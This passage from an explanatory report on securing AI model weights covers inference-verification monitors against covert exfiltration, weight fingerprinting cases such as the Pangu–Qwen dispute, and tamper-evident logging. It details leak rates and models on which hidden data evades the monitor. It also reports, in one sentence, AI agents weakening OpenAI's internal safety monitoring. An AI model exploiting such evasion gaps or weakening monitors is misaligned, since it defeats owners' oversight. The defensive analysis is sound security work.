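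After each answer, the monitor multiplies its evidence by:

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A equals 1 if the answer contains a mismatch where the gap between the leading tokens is at least a given size, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often A equals 1 on an honest server. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers. It is zero unless those answers contained such a mismatch more often than q, and it is capped so that no single answer can cut the evidence by more than half.

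For example, let q be 0.1 and λ be 4. An answer with the mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, and one without it multiplies the evidence by 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. If one honest answer in ten has the mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. Four such answers in a row would raise it from 1 to 448. (The real monitor adjusts λ as it goes. It also runs seven of these calculations with different minimum gaps and averages them, so nobody has to decide in advance which size of gap to watch.)

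The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 200 when α is 0.005. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that threshold, however long the monitor runs. If many honest servers were monitored, and each monitor stopped on reaching 200, the average evidence across all the servers couldn't exceed 1, because the evidence starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow. The evidence also never falls below zero, so if more than one server in 200 had reached 200, those servers alone would push the average above 1. This result is called Ville's inequality.

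There is a further 0.5% chance that the owner set q too low because the honest answers used to estimate it were unusually clean by chance. Adding the two probabilities gives a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 1%.

That guarantee holds only if the honest answers are typical of later traffic. The owner must collect them while the server is clean, using the same model, hardware and software and a similar mix of prompts. After a software update or a change in what customers ask, the owner may have to estimate q again. An accomplice who chooses unusual prompts also breaks the assumption.

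### What the alarm caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two kinds of thief. One controls the server's choice of tokens but doesn't know the seed, so can't predict which token the replay will prescribe. The other knows the seed and can change tokens only where the candidates are nearly tied, where mismatches are common even without tampering. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 streams of 250 answers and recorded when the alarm sounded.

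| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: highest rate tested (bits per token) | Streams caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

When the thief lacked the seed, the monitor caught them in all 1,000 streams for every model, and it flagged no honest streams. Keeping the seed away from the part of the server that an intruder could take over is therefore very valuable, but it is difficult because that server normally does the sampling. One solution is to move sampling to a separate, isolated machine.

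When the thief had the seed, detection depended as much on the model as on the rate of the leak. The monitor caught every stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at the higher rate of 0.0304. Qwen3-30B-A3B produces more mismatches even without a thief, and they more often cross wide gaps, so the thief's changes don't stand out. Slower leaks were harder to catch on any model. At 0.0103 bits per token, the monitor caught only 5.6% of streams on Qwen3-32B.

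The 1,000 streams provide less evidence than 1,000 independent streams would, because each is a random draw from the same 250 answers. The attack streams also consist entirely of answers produced by the thief's altered sampling. A thief who altered only one answer in a hundred would leak the weights more slowly but leave the monitor much less evidence.

A larger set of honest answers might help. The test used only 125 per model to estimate q. Even if a certain kind of mismatch never appeared in those 125, the estimate would have to allow for it occurring in up to 5.6% of honest answers. If it never appeared in 125,000, which a large provider could easily collect, that figure would fall to about 0.006%. More answers would help less with Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose wide-gap mismatches really are more common.

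The same experiment tested an alarm based on the three labels, which sounded at the first token labelled dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of honest streams and in none of the streams from the thief without the seed. It missed that thief because the tokens, though implausible given the seed, ranked near the top of the raw scores and so counted only as suspicious. False alarms can occur because honest sampling sometimes prescribes a low-ranked token, and a rounding error there can produce a mismatch that counts as dangerous.

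The false alarms are expected at a rate of 0.01% per token. The 250 honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B contain about 52,000 tokens, which should include about five dangerous ones by accident. But Rinberg and colleagues never recommended raising the alarm at the first dangerous token, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to supply that rule themselves. The criticism is a good reason not to use the rule, but it does not change the ceiling on the leak, because the ceiling already allows for data carried by suspicious tokens.

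Neither group tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Rinberg and colleagues expect that verification can be adapted to this technique, but some versions accept any sufficiently likely token, which would let a thief hide more data in the answers.

### Large files and small secrets

A leak too slow for the monitor to catch may also be too slow to steal a model. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 0.03 bits per token, roughly the rate that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief needs:

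8 × 10¹² ÷ 0.03 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 270 trillion tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handled about 2 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to figures cited in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). The average request had 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer, so answers made up about a tenth of the total. A thief who altered every answer sent through OpenRouter would need more than three and a half years to send 1 TB, or 83 days if the file were first compressed to a sixteenth of its size.

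A password or an encryption key is small enough that a thief can leak it before the monitor raises an alarm. A typical key has 256 bits, which at 0.0258 bits per token takes about 10,000 tokens to send, or 22 answers of the length that Qwen3-32B gave. The monitor needed a median of 85 answers to catch a thief working at that rate. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights might need only the key. Inference verification protects large files, but owners need to keep valuable small secrets off inference servers.

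Owners can also make hidden data harder to read by withholding the probabilities a model assigns to its most likely tokens. In the experiment, the thieves relied on an accomplice who received these probabilities with each answer. Withholding them blocks that method, though a slower one that needs only the text might still work. Some providers, including Anthropic, don't offer the probabilities.

### Removing the rounding noise

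If a replay could reproduce an honest server's rounding exactly, any mismatch at all would be suspicious and the thief would have no noise to hide in. Cankaya found that this is often possible. Most of the apparent randomness is predictable if the log also records five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed form the server uses
- how the server divides the model among its GPUs
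- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. With these five held constant, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different GPUs of the same type. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need to own the same hardware. For one part of a small Qwen model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values.

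The result has limits. Some software for heavily compressed models adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so its calculations can't be reproduced exactly, even from a log. The emulation program covers only Nvidia hardware and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading ones. An owner can also switch to software that gives the same result at any batch size. Cankaya cites one version that reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own.

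Exact replay still requires a copy of the weights, which the owner of a private model won't want to give to an outsider. A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without seeing the model, but producing one is still very slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single inference with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in a special form of arithmetic. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights.

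Petrie and Mühlhäuser propose another arrangement in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, for parties that don't trust each other's hardware, as two governments might not. All traffic from one side's computers passes through the other side's device, which records a cryptographic commitment to it. The second side then picks outputs at random and asks the first to show that an approved computation would have produced them. The recomputation can take place inside an enclosure that one side controls. So far this is a design, with a plan for a prototype.

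### What an alarm proves

An alarm means that the server sent tokens that the recorded model, seed and settings do not explain. Possible causes include theft and bugs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply, and others got code with obvious errors. Replaying the answers should reveal a fault like that. In tests, Token-DiFR also detected wrong seeds and, within 300 tokens, a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Companies therefore have a reason to run the check even if they think theft by this route is unlikely.

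Investigators can look at where the mismatches occur to help tell a bug from an attack. If they appear on every machine straight after a software update, the update is the likely cause. An intrusion is more plausible if they come from one machine, mostly in answers to a few customers, and the team can then isolate that machine and preserve its files. Rinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the customer account, GPU and software version across alarms, and slowing down the accounts involved in the meantime.

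After confirming an intrusion, investigators still have most of the attribution to do. The replay doesn't decode the hidden message, so they can't tell from it whether the data was weights, a password or a customer's private prompt. The customer account may belong to the accomplice, but it could be stolen or in a false name, and the accomplice may be in a different country from the person who broke into the server. The replay also doesn't show how the intruder got in, or whether an employee, an outsider or an AI system changed the software, so investigators have to look for that in the access records.

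## Recognising a stolen model after it appears elsewhere

An owner who misses a theft may still find the copy later, if the thief publishes the weights or sells access to the model. The owner then has to show that the suspect model descends from its own. Their hashes will not match if the thief has changed even one parameter, and the thief may have trained the model further or altered its structure. Investigators therefore look for a model fingerprint, a measurable trait of a model's weights or answers that shows whether it descends from another model. They can prove much more if they have the suspect model's weights than if they can only ask it questions.

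### A test on two sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two sets of weights are independent, as they would be if each developer had started training from its own random numbers. A null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test tries to disprove. Two models still count as independent if they learned from the same data, or if one learned from the other's answers.

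The test uses the order of a model's hidden units, often called neurons. Each layer has thousands of them, and their numbering is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps units 17 and 502 along with all their connections, the model gives the same answers. The random starting weights influence which unit develops which function, so unit 17 in one model has no special resemblance to unit 17 in an independent one. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy still looks most like the original unit 17.

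The procedure has six steps:

1. Take the same matrix of weights from the same layer of both models. Each row belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Compare every row in one model with every row in the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
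4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original numbering.
5. Convert that measure into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were independent.
6. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units, and each is paired with the unit of the same number, except that 3 is paired with 4 and 4 with 3. Then r = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible pairings score 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%. Real layers give much stronger evidence. Each layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 of these units, so an r of only 0.1 would be about 12 standard deviations from the average for random pairings.

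The p-value is exact if the owner's training treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. The proof assumes nothing about how the suspect model's developer trained it, so the owner doesn't have to trust that developer's account.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models that share the structure of Meta's Llama-7B. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2-7B. Its last column gives the difference between the two models' next-word predictions, on a logarithmic scale where a more negative number means the predictions are more alike.

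| Compared with Llama 2-7B | Descends from it? | p-value from weights | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (the original) | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

Llemma had gone through training on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2, and its match with Llama 2 was still overwhelming. The models' predictions were a poor guide to descent, because those of the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, resembled Llama 2's more closely than those of any of the three descendants did.

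### Reordering, pruning and retraining

A thief who knows about this test can reorder the model's hidden units so that their numbering no longer matches the original's. This doesn't change the model's answers. *FNF* (2026) points out that reordering and rescaling the weights also defeats simpler methods that compare weights directly.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that does not depend on how the units are numbered. In many language models, each hidden unit has one row of weights in a matrix called "gate" and another in a matrix called "up", and the model multiplies the two results. Anyone who moves a unit in one matrix has to move it in the other, or the model's answers change. The second version runs text through the two models being compared and pairs their units twice, once by the gate results and once by the up results. It then checks whether the two pairings agree.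 If the models are related, the pairings should agree however the thief has shuffled the units.

This version has not been proven to give exact p-values, but its scores behaved like p-values in practice. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and every related pair scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

The test also worked on pruned models, which developers make by cutting parts out of larger ones. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B, and Zhu and colleagues could tell which layers of the larger model Meta had kept. In a harder trial, they took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced the block of hidden units in one layer with a new block twice as wide. They started the new block from random numbers and trained it to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test found the match every time. However, they replaced only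 one block at a time, so a thief who rebuilt many of them might be more likely to escape detection.

The researchers also checked that similar training alone doesn't produce a match. They trained two models with the same structure on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Across four tests and four stages of training, the lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16 results.

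### Scores that are high for unrelated models

Other tests compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text. Several use CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that this score can be misleadingly high when the test uses few texts and the model produces many numbers for each. With 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per text, CKA reached 0.976 for unrelated data, which matches the value expected for purely random data, roughly 8,192 ÷ (8,192 + 200). One published test, REEF, uses 200 texts. A corrected form of CKA removes this bias.

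The problem also appears with real models. *FNF* reports high CKA scores for models that are clearly unrelated. Ruichong Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, found REEF scores above 0.8 between early layers of Llama 3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which have no common origin. In that case, an owner who presented a score of 0.8 as proof of theft would accuse an innocent developer.

A dishonest accuser can also fake a match. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, an older test that combines a model's weights with input tokens chosen by the investigator. An automated search kept the inputs that made two models look most alike, until the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B appeared to match Llama 2-7B. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on the inputs before the test, or use a test that needs only the weights, like the six-step one above.

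### When only the answers are available

If a suspect company sells access to its model but keeps the weights private, the original model's owner can only send questions and study the replies. Researchers call this the black-box setting.

An owner can prepare to recognise a stolen model by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt, known as a fingerprint. (*AdaptPrint* (2026) calls deliberately embedded signals watermarks and reserves "fingerprint" for traits a model has naturally.) In Zhang's example, the prompt is a random string and the response is six random characters, 586a99. If the characters are hexadecimal digits, an unrelated model would produce all six by chance about once in 16.8 million tries. Zhang also cites a real case in which rare knowledge served the same purpose. Investigators linked Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM because Llama3-V could read rare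 ancient inscriptions.

But the owner has to plant the secret before the theft, and further training may erase it. A thief might also block odd-looking prompts. Once the owner reveals the secret to prove its case, the thief can train the model to forget it, so the owner needs to plant several secrets.

*KinGuard* (2026) uses a set of special texts instead of a fixed response. The owner trains the model on them repeatedly, then gives the suspect model the first half of each text and compares its continuation with the real second half. *KinGuard* measures success by the AUC, the probability that a planted text scores higher than an ordinary one. Rival methods in the same comparison are scored by how often the secret prompt produces the secret response, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A court also couldn't learn from a high response rate how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated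 model.

Without a planted secret, the owner has to compare the two models' ordinary behaviour. *Stemma* (2026) describes several ways to score how similar it is. One is to count the prompts on which both models continue with the same token. Another is to have both models choose one word from each of many pairs and count how often they agree. Unrelated models also agree on easy prompts, since almost any of them will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A high count is therefore weak evidence until the owner has compared it with counts for many models known to be unrelated, using the same prompts.

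*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each question slightly and checks whether both models' responses change in similar ways. On the LeaFBench benchmark, this method outperformed others that need no extra training, but that ranking does not establish its rate of false accusations. Distillation can also produce similar behaviour without any weights being copied.

A method that works well on the models used to develop it can fail on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tests a shortcut based on the number of tokens that a service reports for each prompt. Services report different counts for models that split text into tokens differently, so matching counts might indicate that two models are related. The method was perfect in development. When its developers fixed the thresholds and tried it on models they had set aside, it gave a result for only 50% of the pairs,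 and among those it identified only 50% of the related ones. If related pairs were as likely as others to give a result, the method would find about a quarter of all related pairs. The counts also depend on the software that prepares the text, which a thief can replace without changing the weights.

A model's owner can compute exact p-values using only a suspect model's answers and the owner's training records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the tendency of models to memorise text from late in training better than text from early in training. The owner checks whether the suspect model has better recall of texts from late in the owner's training run. If the owner shuffled its data at random, an independent model would show that pattern only by chance. The tests require either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models.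 An owner may also be reluctant to show its training data to a court or regulator, though it could disclose only part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### The miqu leak

The model that leaked from Mistral's customer in January 2024 was called miqu-1-70b. It appeared on 4chan, according to The Decoder, and users soon suspected that Mistral had made it. VentureBeat reported that some thought the company had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described it as a watermarked, compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

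Zhu and colleagues later compared the leaked weights with Llama 2-70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two unrelated models of the same structure gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. The fingerprint had survived Mistral's retraining and the compression.

This match isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because Meta had released Llama 2 for other companies to build on. The leaked property was Mistral's version of it. An investigator could have tied the file to Mistral only by comparing it with Mistral's own copy or by reading the watermark. A watermark that differed for each customer could also have shown whose copy had leaked, but Mensch didn't explain what this watermark recorded.

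### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, where they argue that Huawei "upcycled" the Qwen model. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's layers into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

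The test uses four matrices from each layer's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. It calculates each matrix's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. These values, plotted from the first layer to the last, form four curves per model. The test then puts the curves on a common scale and measures how closely two models' curves correlate, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four curves, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The test also found strong similarities where one model was known to derive from another, including a model that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

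Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that HonestAGI had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Reusing code could explain the notice but not a similarity in the weights, which are separate files. The Decoder noted that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

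HonestAGI's test is weak evidence by itself. It reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single value, discarding all information about individual hidden units. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, so the points on a curve aren't independent evidence. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to establish a low rate of false matches, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. Yoon and colleagues themselves warn that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Ruichong Zhang criticises earlier fingerprint tests as a group for lacking p-values and for sometimes matching models that only had similar training data, but he demonstrates the false match on REEF, not on HonestAGI's test.

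Zhang then ran a stronger test on the same two models, and it supported HonestAGI's conclusion. Every language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have 101,486 tokens in common. Zhang calculated the rotation that best lines up one model's lists with the other's. For unrelated models this rotation should look random. If one model descends from the other, it should be close to a simple reordering, or to no change at all. The score, c, measures how close it comes, and for lists of n numbers the p-value is approximately:

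p ≈ n! × e^(−c² ÷ 2)

The factor n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) allows for the number of reorderings the test could have picked. Here n is 5,120, which is also the highest possible score, and c was 3,862. Zhang reports a p-value of 10 to the power of −3,222,373. He warns that rounding errors make the true value much larger and considers a case in which they halve the score. The same formula would then still give a p-value of around 10 to the power of −793,000, far below his threshold of 2 × 10⁻²³. The method found no match between Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between two large models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

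Huawei's denial is hard to reconcile with this result. But Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to download, so Huawei could have obtained it without stealing it. The dispute is over whether Huawei described its model's origins honestly and gave the credit that Qwen's licence required.

### What a match leaves open

A match between two sets of weights is evidence of shared descent, but it doesn't show which model came first. Zhang's method gives the same result if the two models are swapped. He inferred that Huawei had copied Alibaba partly because Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. Release dates can mislead if a thief publishes a stolen model before its owner does, so the owner may need dated training records to show that its version is older.

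Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish a direct copy from a common ancestor either. If two companies each fine-tune Llama 2, their models will match even if neither company has seen the other's files. An owner that built on an open model therefore has to show that the suspect model contains changes the owner made later, such as a fingerprint planted after the two models' histories diverged. Models can also match because they started from the same random weights. Zhang trained small models on different data from the same starting weights and found clear similarities between the trained weights. That explanation is hard to apply to Pangu and Qwen because their vocabularies differ, so the same starting weights would mostly have been assigned to different tokens.

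If the suspect model matches one that its owner never published, theft becomes much more plausible. But a customer may have held the weights under a licence that allowed it to modify them or pass them on, so the investigator has to read the contract. The fingerprint also doesn't show whether an intruder, an employee or a customer moved the file, or who received it first. If the suspect matches one checkpoint much better than earlier ones, the owner can conclude that the copy left after that checkpoint existed, though it could have passed between several parties since then.

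All of these tests need either the suspect model's weights or its answers. A thief who uses the model only in secret, for example to translate intercepted messages, gives the owner neither, so the owner would have to detect the theft from its own records.

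## Keeping logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

An intruder may want to delete the log entries that show the break-in, an insider may want to replace their own account name with a colleague's, and the company that owns the weights may want to hide that its staff ignored an alarm for a week. Strict access rules hinder the intruder and the insider but not the company, which decides who gets access.

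A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect a later change or deletion, whoever made it. It doesn't stop anyone from making the change, so the owner also needs a copy elsewhere to recover the original entries.

### Chaining the entries

The basic tool is the hash, a short code that engineers also use to identify checkpoints. SHA-256, a common way to compute one, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result.

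Storing a hash beside each entry isn't enough. An intruder who edits an entry can compute a new hash for it, and one who deletes an entry can delete its hash as well. Engineers therefore feed each hash into the next:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

In a log of 1,000 entries, editing entry 50 changes its own hash and the 950 that follow. An auditor who kept only the last hash can detect the change by recomputing the chain and comparing the final hashes. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, traces this method to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, who used it to date documents.

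But a computer can recompute 951 hashes almost instantly, so an intruder who controls the machine can edit entry 50 and rebuild the rest. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey proposed that the machine seal each entry with a secret key, compute the next key from that one by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and erase the old key. An intruder who arrives at entry 800 finds the current key but not the earlier ones, and so can't forge the seals on entries 1 to 799. The company needs a safe copy of the first key to check the seals, but it could also use that key to forge the whole log, so the method doesn't protect the record from the company itself.

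### Changing one entry in a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in a pyramid instead of a chain. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how a change spreads. To hash an entry, multiply the number in it by 23 and keep the last two digits. To hash a pair, add three times the left hash to seven times the right hash and keep the last two digits.

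Suppose four log entries record that accounts read 12, 140, 7 and 30 GB of weights, and the entries' hashes are 76, 20, 61 and 90. The second entry records someone reading a whole 70-billion-parameter model, and an intruder later changes the 140 to 14.

| Hash of | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | 140 × 23 = 3,220 → 20 | 14 × 23 = 322 → 22 |
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 76 + 7 × 20 = 368 → 68 | 3 × 76 + 7 × 22 = 382 → 82 |
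| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 61 + 7 × 90 = 813 → 13 | 13 (no change) |
| Everything (the root) | 3 × 68 + 7 × 13 = 295 → 95 | 3 × 82 + 7 × 13 = 337 → 37 |

Anyone who wrote down 95 beforehand can tell that the log has changed. But if the intruder writes 40 GB instead of 14, the change goes undetected, because entry 2 hashes to 20 again (40 × 23 = 920) and the root is still 95. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results instead of the toy example's 100, so in practice an intruder can't find a match like that.

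With a tree, the company can also prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others. For entry 2, it hands over the entry and two hashes, 76 for entry 1 and 13 for entries 3 and 4. The auditor computes 20, then 68, then 95, and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so for a million entries the company needs:

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, rounded up to 20 hashes

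20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

With a chain, the auditor would have to work through every entry after the one in question. Crosby and Wallach described an early tree-based log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Its proofs were about 3 KB each for a log of 80 million events, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to AI agents. That is more than the 864 bytes that 27 bare hashes would take, but still very small.

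### Certificate Transparency as a working model

Merkle trees already protect a large part of the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate for the bank's site to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system of public logs that lets the bank discover such certificates. Version 2.0 is experimental, but Certificate Transparency as a whole covers billions of certificates.

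It works in four steps:

1. The authority submits a certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set period.
2. The operator adds it to a Merkle tree, and regularly signs and publishes the root.
3. Monitors download every new entry, recompute the root and look for certificates that nobody should have issued.
4. Auditors check that each new tree still contains the whole of the previous one.

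For step 4, the operator supplies a consistency proof. Suppose the toy log grows from four entries to seven, and the three new entries together hash to 40. An auditor who holds the old root, 95, needs only the 40 to work out the new root: 3 × 95 + 7 × 40 = 565, which gives 65. If someone has since changed entry 2 to 14 GB, the left half of the tree hashes to 37 and the new root is 91 instead of 65. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

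Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism works for any data, so an AI developer could log key releases and reads of its weights in the same way. Unlike certificates, which are public, a list of who opened which checkpoint is sensitive, so the developer could publish only the roots, keep the entries private, and show particular entries to an investigator with a proof for each.

### Witnesses and timestamps

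A dishonest operator can keep two trees, one for the regulator and one for everyone else. Each would pass all the checks above, and only someone who compared the two roots would notice. RFC 9162 tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party and doesn't define how they should compare roots.

*NovaFabric* adopts a solution from Syta and colleagues, in which independent witnesses sign each new root and nobody accepts a root without their signatures. A witness can check the consistency proof before signing, and should refuse to sign two different roots for a log of the same length.

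If a root needs signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If two signatures were enough, the company could deceive everyone by showing one tree to one pair of witnesses and a different tree to another pair, without any witness breaking the rules.

The witnesses for a log of weight access could be an auditor, an insurer, a university and regulators in two countries. Each would see only a 32-byte root and the hashes in the consistency proof. If three witnesses had to sign and no country had more than two, a government that ordered a company to rewrite its log would also need the cooperation of at least one witness abroad.

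Cloud providers offer simpler integrity checks, but these usually require trusting the provider. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, supplies hashes of its log files. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this protection fails when the provider is a party to the dispute, as Amazon might be if one of its employees had copied a customer's weights.

The time in a log entry comes from the machine's own clock, which an administrator can change. To get a time from an outside source, the company sends a root to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. Anyone can later confirm that the root existed by then. RFC 3161 describes the usual procedure. If the 15:00 root covers an entry and the 14:00 root does not, the company added that entry between those times.

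An event could have happened before its entry was written. An intruder can also alter a new entry unnoticed until the next root is published, so publishing roots every minute is better than every hour. In Certificate Transparency, a certificate can stay hidden from auditors for up to twice the permitted delay, because the operator may take the full delay to add it and may then serve a root that is as old as that delay.

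### Missing entries and false ones

The hashes, witnesses and timestamps show that nobody changed an entry after a certain time, but not that the log is complete or that its entries were true. If an intruder stops the logging software before copying a file, the log will have no entry for the copying. The log also preserves a false reason that an engineer enters when requesting access, just as it would a true one.

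Crosby and Wallach build this limit into their design. They promise to detect tampering only for events that the machine recorded before an attacker took control of it, and they note that nobody knows when that happened. If an intruder took over a server at 02:00, investigators can trust the entries covered by the last root before then, but they have to establish the time of the takeover from other evidence.

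Certificate Transparency has a way to enforce complete logging that a log of weight access mostly lacks. Browsers can refuse any certificate without a log's signed timestamp, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an impostor, but stolen weights run equally well whether or not anyone logged the theft.

The owner can impose a similar rule on the release of decryption keys by having the key system withhold a key until the log server confirms that it has stored the entry. If the log server failed, the owner would then be unable to load its own models, and some owners may not accept that risk. The rule also does not cover weights already in an inference server's memory.

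### Checks for gaps

Some omissions are easy to catch. If each machine numbers its entries, a jump from 4,016 to 4,018 shows that one is missing. If each also writes a "still running" entry every minute, a few minutes of silence can trigger an alarm. These checks work well against crashes, lost connections and clumsy tampering. But an intruder who controls the logging software can keep the numbering and the regular entries going while leaving out the entries that would expose the intrusion.

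The log should therefore be on a separate server, run by people who have no control over the weights and whose accounts the weights' administrators can't use. Machines should send their entries there immediately, so that an intruder who arrives later can alter only the local copy. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). This is another reason to keep logs out of reach of the system they record.

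Hardware attestation can show whether a machine started with the approved logging software. At startup, a security chip records a hash of each program that loads, then signs the list with a key that never leaves the chip. A verifier compares the list with the approved hashes, and a modified logger fails the comparison. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) cites systems that go further and protect logging inside a sealed-off part of the processor. *Right to History* cites a design with an append-only memory in the most trusted part of a machine, which slowed the system by only about 4%.

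Attestation covers what the machine loaded, so the machine can still pass after an intruder exploits a flaw in approved software. The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker, which may be difficult if a rival government controls that company.

Comparing independent counts makes theft harder to hide, because the thief has to falsify several records that different people control. For example, if a company loads a 1 TB model onto six inference servers in a day and its rules require one key release per load, its records should show six key releases for that day.

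| Count | Kept by | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key releases | Key system | 6 | 6 |
| Data read from the weights file | Storage system | 6 TB | 7 TB |
| Data sent from storage to the six servers | Network equipment | 6 TB | 6 TB |

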